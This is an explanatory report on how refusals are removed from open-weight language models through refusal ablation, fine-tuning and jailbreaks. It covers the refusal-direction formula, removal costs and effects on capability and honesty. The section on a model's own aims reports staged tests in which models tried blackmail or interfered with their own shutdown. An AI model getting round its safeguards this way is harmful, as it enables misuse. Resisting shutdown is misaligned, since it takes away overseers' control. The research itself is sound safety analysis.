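# Removing safety training from open-weight AI models, and the demand for uncensored versions

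## What is safety training, and what counts as removing it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others, including Meta, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download, run and alter. Before publishing a model, these developers usually train it to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware or bomb-making instructions. This part of the model's training is called safety training, and a response in which the model declines a request is called a refusal.

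Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can undo its safety training, and many people do. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts more than a thousand accounts that have published altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A published model that someone has altered so that it seldom refuses requests is usually called an uncensored model. Researchers broaden the term in different ways, though, and some of the models they include never had any safety training. The conclusions we can draw from the popularity of uncensored models depend a good deal on which models are counted.

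### How a model learns to refuse

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of its small processing units affects the next. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of the two models it describes has 20.9 billion parameters, fits in a file of under 14 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the file of weights. The term "open source" implies more than most developers release, since they keep the training data and code private, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

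Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the model's training, including where refusals come in. The institute first trained the model to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little or no training in conversation. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

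Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. For Olmo 3 it had three steps: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Fine-tuning in general means any further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and it can remove refusals as well as add them. The 32-billion-parameter "thinking" version scored 64.8 on the institute's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 65.3 after preference tuning and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. A later version, with about three times as much reinforcement learning, scored 83.6.

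Safety training is a small part of the work of making a model. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days spent on the large model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the recipe for the chat version of Olmo 3, lists about 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. One safety dataset supplies 10,957 of them, about 0.5%, and other safety datasets add more.

Developers can also filter harmful material out of the pre-training data. OpenAI did this for its gpt-oss models, targeting hazardous biological knowledge above all, and then taught refusals in post-training. Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning the material, whereas refusal training teaches it not to share what it knows. This helps explain why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

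*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that even base models refuse some harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds regular reflection on safety into pre-training. For one set of attacks, the success rate against the resulting base model fell from 9.89% to 1.01%. Most published base models can still fairly be described as having no safety training, but that is the developer's choice and could change.

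### Four things called alignment

Safety training serves the larger goal of alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". They add that the humans may be developers, users or society as a whole. Alignment covers at least four properties, and a model can have some without the others.

A model that follows the user's intent does the task the user had in mind. Refusing harmful requests sometimes requires deliberately going against that intent. Honesty is a separate property. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that only praises a haiku that a user shows it, even though the haiku has the wrong number of syllables. The response misleads the user without revealing any dangerous information. An aligned model also does not pursue goals that it acquired by accident in training and that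 neither the developer nor the user chose.

Refusal is the only one of the four that an uncensored model lacks by definition, though much of the vocabulary obscures this. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes alignment as training that keeps models from producing harmful or undesired output, and calls models that have lost their safeguards "dealigned". Yet a nurse who wants straight answers about lethal drug doses may find that the uncensored version follows her intent better than the original did. Experiments are needed to show whether honesty and the absence of stray aims survive the loss of refusals, but calling a model "dealigned" implies that they don't.

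### Filters around the model

A hosted chatbot is more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. That software includes filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trains its models to respond safely, then adds a second layer of protection with classifiers, which sort safe from unsafe content. The company has also released the weights of one such classifier so that others can use it with their own systems.

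People who run an open-weight model can also leave its external filter switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and someone running a model at home can simply not start the filter. OpenAI acknowledged this by calling its document on gpt-oss a "model card" rather than a "system card", because other people will build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe.

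Only the safeguards in an open-weight model's weights are sure to come with the download. 10a Labs makes the same distinction and reserves "uncensoring" for techniques that intentionally remove trained refusals. Some developers try to make removal harder by building tamper-resistant safeguards into the weights, designed to survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Casper and colleagues don't expect any of these safeguards to survive indefinitely. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous.

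### Removed, bypassed, eroded or never installed

Removing safety training means deliberately changing a model's weights so that it seldom refuses what its developer trained it to refuse. People do this by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance, merging it with a model that is already uncensored, or using refusal ablation. Refusal ablation, also called abliteration, edits the model so that it can no longer represent the internal signal that triggers refusal.

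Ordinary and uncensored models both carry out some unsafe requests and refuse others, so the difference between them is one of degree. It is usually measured by the compliance rate, the share of unsafe test requests that a model carries out in part or in full. Sokhansanj found an average rate of 80.0% for modified models and 19.2% for unmodified ones.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply despite its safety training, for example by splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps. It doesn't remove the training, because the model's weights stay the same. Sokhansanj stresses that a jailbreak takes some skill and that the provider of a hosted model may patch the gap, whereas a model with altered weights complies by design for everyone who copies it.

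Safety training can also erode by accident. If a firm fine-tunes a model to draft legal letters, the model may refuse less often than before, even though the training examples contained nothing objectionable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Qi and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning on benign data degrades safety, and Casper and colleagues list benign fine-tuning among the modifications that can bring out harmful behaviour. Because the firm weakened the safeguards unintentionally, its model is not evidence that anybody wanted them removed.

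Some developers release models with little safety training to begin with. These include most base models and some finished assistants. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release from the French company Mistral, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. That is not far below Sokhansanj's average for models that people had modified on purpose, although the two studies used different requests, so the comparison is rough.

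### Three doubtful cases

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, so it had no safety training to remove. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, still count it as uncensored, because they apply the word to any model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards and can therefore produce harmful content. That definition is reasonable for a study of cybercrime, since a criminal cares what a model will do and not how it came to do it. Lin and colleagues report more than 19 million downloads of the model, but people download base models to build many different things, so the figure can't show a demand for removing safety training.

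Models built on a base model are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues describe a chat model trained from Mistral-7B-v0.1 on conversations from which its makers had deliberately deleted the alignment material. This is not strictly a removal, because the makers withheld safety training rather than stripping it from the weights. The model still counts as uncensored, and it is relevant to the demand for such models.

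Role-play models raise a different problem, because the label doesn't show whether anyone deliberately removed the refusals. Sokhansanj gathered 8,608 repositories by searching for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay". A role-play model is one fine-tuned to speak as a fictional character. Its maker may have removed the refusals so that it will write sex or violence, or may only have wanted livelier dialogue and weakened the refusals as a side effect. The refusals may also be intact. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's compliance rate with that of the model it came from, and checking what the maker wrote about the purpose. It counts as a removal only if compliance clearly rose and the intention was stated or obvious.

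A company might retrain a Chinese model that declines to discuss topics on which the state enforces an official line, so that it answers those questions but otherwise behaves as before. The word "uncensored," in its ordinary sense, fits this version better than any other. But if the model still refuses requests for help with weapons or fraud as often as it did before, the company has removed some refusals without removing the safety training. Counting this version with fully uncensored models would overstate the demand for those models.

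That verdict rests on a judgement about what is harmful, which the original developer might dispute. Makers of uncensored models make the same argument against Western companies. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular removal tool, complained to NPR of a "very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable". Even someone who rejects that complaint when it comes to bombs can accept that safety training reflects its developer's view of where the limits lie.

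### A short history

Removing safety training began as a skilled hobby. In 2023, people in the open-model community were fine-tuning models on conversations from which they had deleted the refusals. Academic researchers showed the same year that a little further training could undo the safety training of finished chat models. Refusal ablation followed in 2024, after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Lin and colleagues note that this method needs no further training and so costs less. It still required a working knowledge of how models are built, until an automated tool reduced the procedure to one command in November 2025. 10a Labs attributes 54% of the new original uncensored models of early 2026 to that tool. In May 2026, NPR reported that the process takes as little as a few minutes.

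### Followers and what they inherit

A follower is anyone who uses or builds on a model or method that another developer released first, including students, hobbyists, companies adapting a model for their customers, rival developers and governments. Bengio and colleagues observe that downstream developers inherit a released model's flaws. Desirable behaviors carry over too, and inherited alignment refers to the trained dispositions, including refusals, that a follower receives with a released model.

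Open models vary widely in how much safety training their users inherit. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared model families under attack and found OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma the safest, with Mistral's models among the three most vulnerable families. Someone who starts with one of the weaker families has little safety training to remove.

People have worried that capability would outrun safety in open models for about as long as those models have existed. In June 2023, Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* warned that models were becoming more capable of harm as their general capabilities grew, while open development was rapidly making them cheaper to train and run. When someone downloads a model's weights, they get all of its alignment along with its capabilities, because the same file holds both. After that, they decide whether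 to keep the alignment. The developer can't recall the file or make anyone install a safer version later.

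## Why can refusals be removed so cheaply?

A model's refusals and knowledge are stored together in a file of billions of unlabelled numbers. The refusals can still be removed cheaply, without retraining much of the model or breaking it, because safety training changes a model far less than the difference in behaviour suggests. The clearest evidence comes from a 2024 discovery about what happens inside a model just before it refuses.

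### The refusal direction

As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps an internal state for each token, which is a list of numbers (thousands in a large model). Each layer takes the list as input and adds to its values. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token.

Just as two numbers can mark a point on a map, a list of thousands of numbers marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As on a map, moving in one direction means changing the numbers in a fixed ratio, such as adding three to the first for every four added to the second.

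In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusal has its own direction in a model's internal state. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its state just before it answered each one. They then subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one. The difference, r, is a direction pointing from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. Each model has many such directions because its state changes from layer to layer, so the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

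To erase the direction from a state, they measured how far the state extends along r and subtracted exactly that much:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Here x is the original state, x′ is the state after erasure, and r̂ is the arrow r scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products.

Suppose a state had only two numbers. If the harmful instructions average (9, 6) and the harmless ones (6, 2), then r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the state (10, 5) extends 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 units along r̂, so the formula subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8), and leaves (4, −3). A harmless request with the state (7, 1) extends only 5 units, so the formula subtracts (3, 4) and also leaves (4, −3). The two states are now identical because they differed only along the refusal direction. In a real model, the erasure leaves all the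 other dimensions unchanged, so the state still represents what the request is about.

Conversely, adding r to the harmless state (7, 1) gives (10, 5), the state of the harmful request.

Arditi and colleagues first applied the formula while the model was running, then showed that making the same subtraction once, in the weights that write to the state, has an identical effect. This edit is called refusal ablation, and it produces an ordinary model file.

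### Evidence from both sides

The experiment covered 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction erased, they largely stopped refusing, and a separate model trained to recognise harmful text detected it in their responses. Adding the direction to the models' states on 100 harmless instructions made them refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous" and might strain the body.

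Adding the direction to an innocent request, such as the one about yoga, makes the model refuse fluently and invent a reason. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction as a signal to start refusing. Erasing the direction would not on its own have shown this, because the erasure might simply have broken some machinery that refusals need.

Some further evidence comes from jailbreaks that place a string of apparent gibberish after a harmful request to get a model to comply. Arditi and colleagues tried one such string on 128 requests that the smallest Qwen model normally refuses. It lowered the refusal signal to roughly the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. This was only one string and one model, but it suggests that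 a jailbreak can work by suppressing the same signal that ablation deletes.

Ablation worked better on some models than on others. On another set of 159 harmful requests, it raised the share that Qwen 7B carried out from 7% to 79%. For Llama 2 70B, the share rose only from 0% to 4% when the model received its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the ablated model carried out 63%. The prompt offers little protection because anyone running the model can leave it out, but the result suggests that Llama 2 had some other way of producing refusals.

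Arditi and colleagues named the refusal direction for its effect, and they allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or something that has no simple name. It may well represent other things too, since *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) finds that ablated models make more optimistic decisions on a task that never provokes a refusal.

### What safety training leaves in place

In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), a post that previewed the paper, the team describes first looking for something more elaborate, a "refusal circuit" of individual components that together produce refusals. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them and moved on. In hindsight they thought this made sense, because models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning, and other research had begun to suggest that fine-tuning mostly makes small adjustments to what is already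 in a model and adds little that is new.

One explanation is that refusal passes through a bottleneck. Requests for phishing emails, bombs and defamatory articles have little in common, but they all activate a single "should refuse" feature, which then keeps the model refusing for the rest of its reply. Blocking that feature therefore stops many kinds of refusal at once.

Other studies are consistent with this explanation. Lee and colleagues, cited by Arditi and colleagues, trained a model to be less toxic and found that they could undo the change by rescaling a small number of weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up about 3% of a model's parameters and are separate from those that make it useful.

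A model learns the knowledge behind a forbidden answer in pre-training, and neither safety training nor its removal changes that knowledge much. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9 on a broad test of academic knowledge before ablation and 79.8 after. Someone who removes refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything, which is a large part of why removal is so cheap.

### More than one direction

Later work found that the geometry of refusal is more complicated. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for regions in which every direction controls refusal, and found regions they call concept cones. A cone contains all the directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. In every model they tested, they found refusal cones with up to five dimensions.

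*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the categories are related but clearly distinct. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off, in which fewer refusals of harmless requests came with fewer refusals of harmful ones. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of features that drive refusal, while other features, specific to each category, shape the style of the refusal. A single direction can therefore be an effective way to control refusal even if it describes refusal poorly, though some components of refusal remain after ablation.

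Developers can use the differences between categories to target some refusals more than others. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin of the security company Cracken AI wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They edited Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, aiming to remove only its refusals about cybersecurity. On their own test set, those refusals fell from 100% to 7%. The model still refused every request for explicit content and 75% of requests involving violence, but refusals of privacy violations dropped to 44%. The effect was weaker on public benchmarks, where cybercrime refusals fell from 88% to 51%. Even so, such a selective edit would be hard to explain if all refusals depended on exactly the same direction inside the model.

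Hadetskyi and colleagues also applied one standard edit to 24 models, and the results varied widely. The refusal rate fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B, and it did not fall in Mistral-Large. They conclude that the type of safety training predicts a model's susceptibility better than its size does. The two Qwen models fit this conclusion poorly, because the paper lists the same type of training for both. A model that resists this edit isn't necessarily safe. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that automated tools can still remove refusals from models such as Mistral-Large, but the models then lose refusals in every category.

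Models also appear to encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The preview post by Arditi's team describes a 2023 experiment in which Zou and colleagues found directions that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and that stayed accurate even when a jailbreak string had made the model refuse less. Young cites more recent papers that also find harmfulness and refusal encoded separately. The original method probably mixes the two, because the harmful instructions it averaged were also the ones that models refused. An ablated model may therefore still encode a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

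If refusal is more complicated than it looked in 2024, newer models' refusals might be harder to remove. The developer of a recent removal method says they are, and calls the older technique "woefully inadequate" for the latest generation. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. He gave every model the same search budget and counted how many of 972 harmful requests it still refused afterwards. With methods that erase directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower than their predecessors' to 37 points higher. With the recent method, which instead adjusts the weights so that the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones, they ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

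Only the increase in the OLMo family, with the direction-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation expected between repeated runs. Young's figures also depend on the fixed budget, and a more persistent attacker might remove more refusals. Some newer models retain more of their refusals, but two years of new releases have not made removal harder across all models.

### Why fine-tuning works too

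Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance can remove refusals without any theory of how directions in the model's activations produce them. If safety training changed the model only slightly, a small amount of further training can undo the change.

Qi and colleagues offered a more specific explanation in 2025. As Hadetskyi and colleagues summarise it, current safety training is "shallow", meaning that its effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Each token a model generates depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I can't" will usually continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" will usually continue as an answer. Training can therefore make a model look thoroughly safe mainly by changing how its replies begin, and fine-tuning only has to change the probabilities of a few words to undo that.

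A test of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives this account some support. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried several ways around the model's refusals on behalf of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the results. Without changing the weights, the testers got the model to comply 64% of the time by telling it a cover story, and 92% of the time by writing the start of its reasoning for it, as if it had already decided to go ahead.

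The refusal direction also fits the shallow-training account. Arditi and colleagues measured the direction just before the first word of the reply, when a model with shallow safety training would be selecting its opening words. Young cites an experiment in which developers trained models on longer refusals, so that the signal was less concentrated. Ablation then cut refusals by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary models.

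It may also explain why training on harmless examples can accidentally weaken refusals. Most of these examples start directly with the task, so together they could weaken the model's habit of opening with a refusal.

Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards from some models whose weights are secret, because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports removing the safeguards from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 while preserving the quality of its responses, and finds that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are vulnerable to the same attack. Ablation requires the weights, but it is simpler for people who have them because it needs only harmful requests, not harmful answers.

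### What removal costs

Fine-tuning had made removing refusals cheap by 2023, and ablation made it cheaper. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5. They argued that publishing the method added little risk, partly because fine-tuning could already remove refusals and partly because the base models behind all 13 chat models they studied were public.

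At that point, removal mainly required expertise. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. He said in WYSU's report that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. A cheap laptop can hold only a small model. Young needed a single data-centre chip for each of his models, the largest of which had about 32 billion parameters.

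Removing refusals costs more for very large models, and GLM-5.3 is the best example with a published price. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) gives its size as 753 billion parameters. Vonk reports that Anthropic's team spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing the model's refusals. (A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.) The model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests before the edit and between 2% and 12% afterwards. The team estimated that people who had done this before would need about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200.

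GLM-5.3 is about 11 times as large as the model that Arditi and colleagues stripped of refusals for under $5, but the work cost nearly 900 times as much. Size can't explain all of that difference. Much of it was probably due to trial and error, since Anthropic's team thought experience would cut the work by almost three quarters. The study by Hadetskyi and colleagues also suggests that costs can be lower. They used about 600 GPU-hours for all 24 of their models, including Kimi K2, and tried six strengths of edit on each. At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures, that is about $50 per model, though the largest must have cost more than the average and some of the edits removed few refusals.

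Removal is also quick. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for further safety work. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates their release on Hugging Face to 28 August. Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days. The two extra weeks of preparation were therefore followed by at most a few days in which every public copy still had its refusals.

For a model of this size, the hardware is a bigger obstacle than the safety training. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, which is little more than two bits per parameter, so the figure must be for a heavily compressed copy. Less compressed versions need a data-centre machine. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting one with eight GPUs costs $16 an hour, or about $11,500 for a month of continuous use. The $1,200 cost for an experienced team to remove the refusals would cover just over three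 days on that machine, and the $4,400 that Anthropic's team spent would cover eleven and a half.

A business or criminal group that uses the model heavily would soon spend more on running it than on removing its refusals. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for the unmodified GLM-5.3, or $4,400 per billion. On one set of benchmark tasks, the model cost an average of $0.68 per task, so about 1,800 tasks cost as much as an experienced team would spend on removal.

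Most users pay nothing for removal because they can download a free copy that someone else has already modified. Their only expense is a machine to run it on.

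## What remains of a model's alignment after removal?

Removal takes away a model's refusals, but alignment also includes following the user's intent, being honest and not pursuing aims of its own. Researchers have counted refusals in dozens of modified models and tested the knowledge and reasoning of many of them. Few have looked at honesty, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether ablated models are more likely to pursue their own aims.

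### Refusal

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested the kind of models that people download. From the 8,608 repositories in the study, Sokhansanj selected 20 modified models, favouring the larger and more recent ones in each family, and added five original models for comparison. Each model received 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as fraud, disinformation, discrimination and breaches of EU or Chinese rules. All but three were plain requests with no jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 drafted the prompts and Sokhansanj edited them by hand, avoiding the standard public test sets because the makers of uncensored models might have trained on them.

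GPT-5 then sorted the answers into six categories. To check the grading, Sokhansanj labelled 300 randomly chosen answers by hand. On whether the model had complied, GPT-5's grades matched 99.7% of these labels and Llama 3.3 70B's matched only 68.3%, so the choice of grader matters a lot. But Sokhansanj alone edited the prompts and labelled the answers. The check shows that GPT-5 applied the categories as Sokhansanj did, and a second person might have applied them differently.

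The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%. One weakly trained original, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39%. The other four originals averaged about 14%.

Sokhansanj counted failed and nonsensical answers as refusals. These made up about 3% of the modified models' answers and none of the originals', so counting them this way lowered the 80% figure by at most about three points. Model size made little difference. A 14-billion-parameter model ranked sixth, ahead of several much larger ones. The subject of the request mattered more. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with prompts about bias rose least. Sokhansanj suggests that people who make uncensored models care less about removing that kind of refusal.

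These averages compare two groups of models, not each modified model with its own original. Young made the paired comparison and also checked what the models produced when they didn't refuse. In his main experiment, a classifier judged 75.1% of the ablated models' non-refusals to be harmful. The other quarter weren't harmful by that classifier's standard, so a fall in the refusal rate overstates how much more harmful help a model gives.

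### Following the user's intent

Removal can bring a model closer to what its user wants. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs language models on its own machines to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, built 5,200 prompts from 100 extracts of such rulings. All of these requests are ordinary work for a court clerk. Llama 3.3 70B refused 6.8% of them before ablation and none afterwards.

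After ablation, the model still attached warnings about the content to 5.1% of its answers, down from 7.9%. A comment on how horrific an offence was does not belong in a translation for a court. The remaining warnings also suggest that this behaviour depends only partly on the signal that ablation removes. On a smaller set of prompts, a one-sentence instruction identifying the court halved the refusal rate without changing the weights.

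Young's results suggest that the benefit extends beyond courts. He gave his edited models 350 harmless prompts of the kind that cautious models sometimes refuse, and 41 of the 42 models refused significantly fewer than the original versions did.

Ablation does little damage to a model's performance on most standard tests. Young averaged each model's scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming, and the changes after ablation ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. He also tested eight ablated models published by others. Four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model, and their average scores were within one point of the unmodified model's.

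*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compares removing the refusal direction with removing a random one. Removing the refusal direction changed five of six models' scores on 1,000 academic questions by less than one point. The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, but scored 74.8% with a random direction removed. With 1,000 questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

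Harder tests show larger losses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles. With two exceptions, ablation lowered the scores, typically by 5–30% of their original value. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), an earlier paper by Young, gives a likely reason for mathematics tests. When an answer depends on many precise steps, a small disturbance early on can spoil everything after it. Such errors have little chance to build up when the model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter.

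The methods also differ. Young used automated searches that limited how far each edit could shift a model's output, and his conclusions apply to models with their reasoning mode switched off. Even with this limit, one variant of the edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores by 21.4 points on average and by 53 points on one programming test. Anyone choosing an uncensored model for demanding work would need to test that particular copy.

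Users may also blame ablation for faults it didn't cause. While preparing the experiment in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła found that a published ablated version of Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła discarded the affected results and reran that part of the experiment with the correct template. An ordinary user would probably have concluded that ablation had made the model less capable.

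### Honesty and flattery

A model can be wrong without being dishonest, so a test of honesty has to establish how the model answers without pressure to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does this by comparing the model's answer to a prompt that pressures it to give a false answer with its answers to several neutral prompts about the same fact. The test counts a lie if the neutral answers agree with each other and the answer under pressure contradicts them. There seem to be no published MASK results for ablated models, and no published benchmark of whether ablation makes models more likely to flatter users.

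The nearest substitute is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Wuhrmann and colleagues found that ablation lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 7.1 points, although its scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one point. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) reports losses of 0.5, 1.2, 6.0 and 9.6 points in four small ablated models. That study used a shortened version of the test, so the smaller losses could be noise, but all five models got worse. TruthfulQA measures accuracy, so the lower scores mean that users would receive more false answers, but they don't show that the models had begun to lie.

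One possible explanation is that a model that can no longer refuse also becomes readier to agree. Fafuła's experiment offers some support. He had two models and their ablated versions play the research director of an investment fund and predict each week whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. All four received the same briefings, and together they made 21,600 predictions. The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often. None of the four showed any skill at the task.

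Each model also had to write a truthful sentence against its own decision. In these sentences, words expressing uncertainty fell after ablation from 3.68 to 2.73 per hundred in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. But Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly while Qwen's rose, so ablation didn't simply make the models overconfident. Fafuła did not test whether general agreeableness explained the optimism.

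In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, a study of political bias, Ko (2026) asked models to judge pairs of opposing statements, many of them about Taiwan. Ablation barely changed one model's overall political position. Most of the change came from the model saying "yes" more often to both sides, which looks more like agreeableness than a new opinion.

Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, mainly wanted to know whether ablation removes a political slant. In Qwen, ablation removed every refusal to discuss the 1989 killings at Tiananmen and moved the model's answers somewhat closer to Taiwan's position. But the ablated model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether Ko asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. Someone who wants a candid answer on a censored subject may therefore still get much of the slant from the original training.

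Samuel Hunter is a senior scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. He told NPR, in a report published by WYSU, that some ablated models have a "bubbly persona" and respond to a dangerous plan with remarks like "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". He worries about the effect on an isolated person who hears only such encouragement.

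Hunter's remark is based on demonstrations rather than measurements, and it doesn't explain the model's enthusiasm. Many ordinary chatbots respond to a plan for a birthday party in the same tone. Ablation may have left the model's tone unchanged and only stopped it from refusing requests about bombs. Comparing how warmly the original and ablated versions respond to harmless but foolish plans would help show whether ablation changed the tone.

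Removal may even make some of a model's reports about itself more accurate. In an experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers planted a concept in a model's internal state and asked whether it detected anything unusual. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Ablation improved the score in all five models, with peak gains between 14.6 and 58.2 percentage points, while removing a random direction mostly gave no improvement. Safety training may discourage models from reporting anything about their internal states, even when there is something to report. The experiment tested a very specialised kind of self-report, but its results are evidence against the assumption that a model without refusals must be less honest in every way.

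### Aims of its own

Researchers test for unintended goals by placing a model in a staged situation where its goal conflicts with human control. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews several such tests. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model discovered that an executive planned to shut it down later that day. When the researchers deliberately closed off less harmful options, most of the models tested tried blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some runs. In another test, xAI's Grok 4 interfered with its own shutdown about 90% of the time. Anthropic stressed that its scenarios were artificial and that it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

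These were ordinary models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, so refusal training clearly doesn't rule out self-directed behaviour. Nobody seems to have run the same scenarios on an ablated model and its original, and the result is hard to predict. In the blackmail scenario no user asks for anything harmful, so the refusal signal may stay low throughout, and removing it might not change the model's behaviour.

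However, a reasoning model might begin planning something harmful and then stop, using a mechanism related to refusal. If so, ablation could remove this safeguard. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that the refusal directions measured at the end of a prompt had little in common with those measured during the model's reasoning. An edit based on the prompt alone could therefore leave much of the mechanism that operates during reasoning in place, but only a direct test would show whether it does.

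### When fine-tuning changes more than refusals

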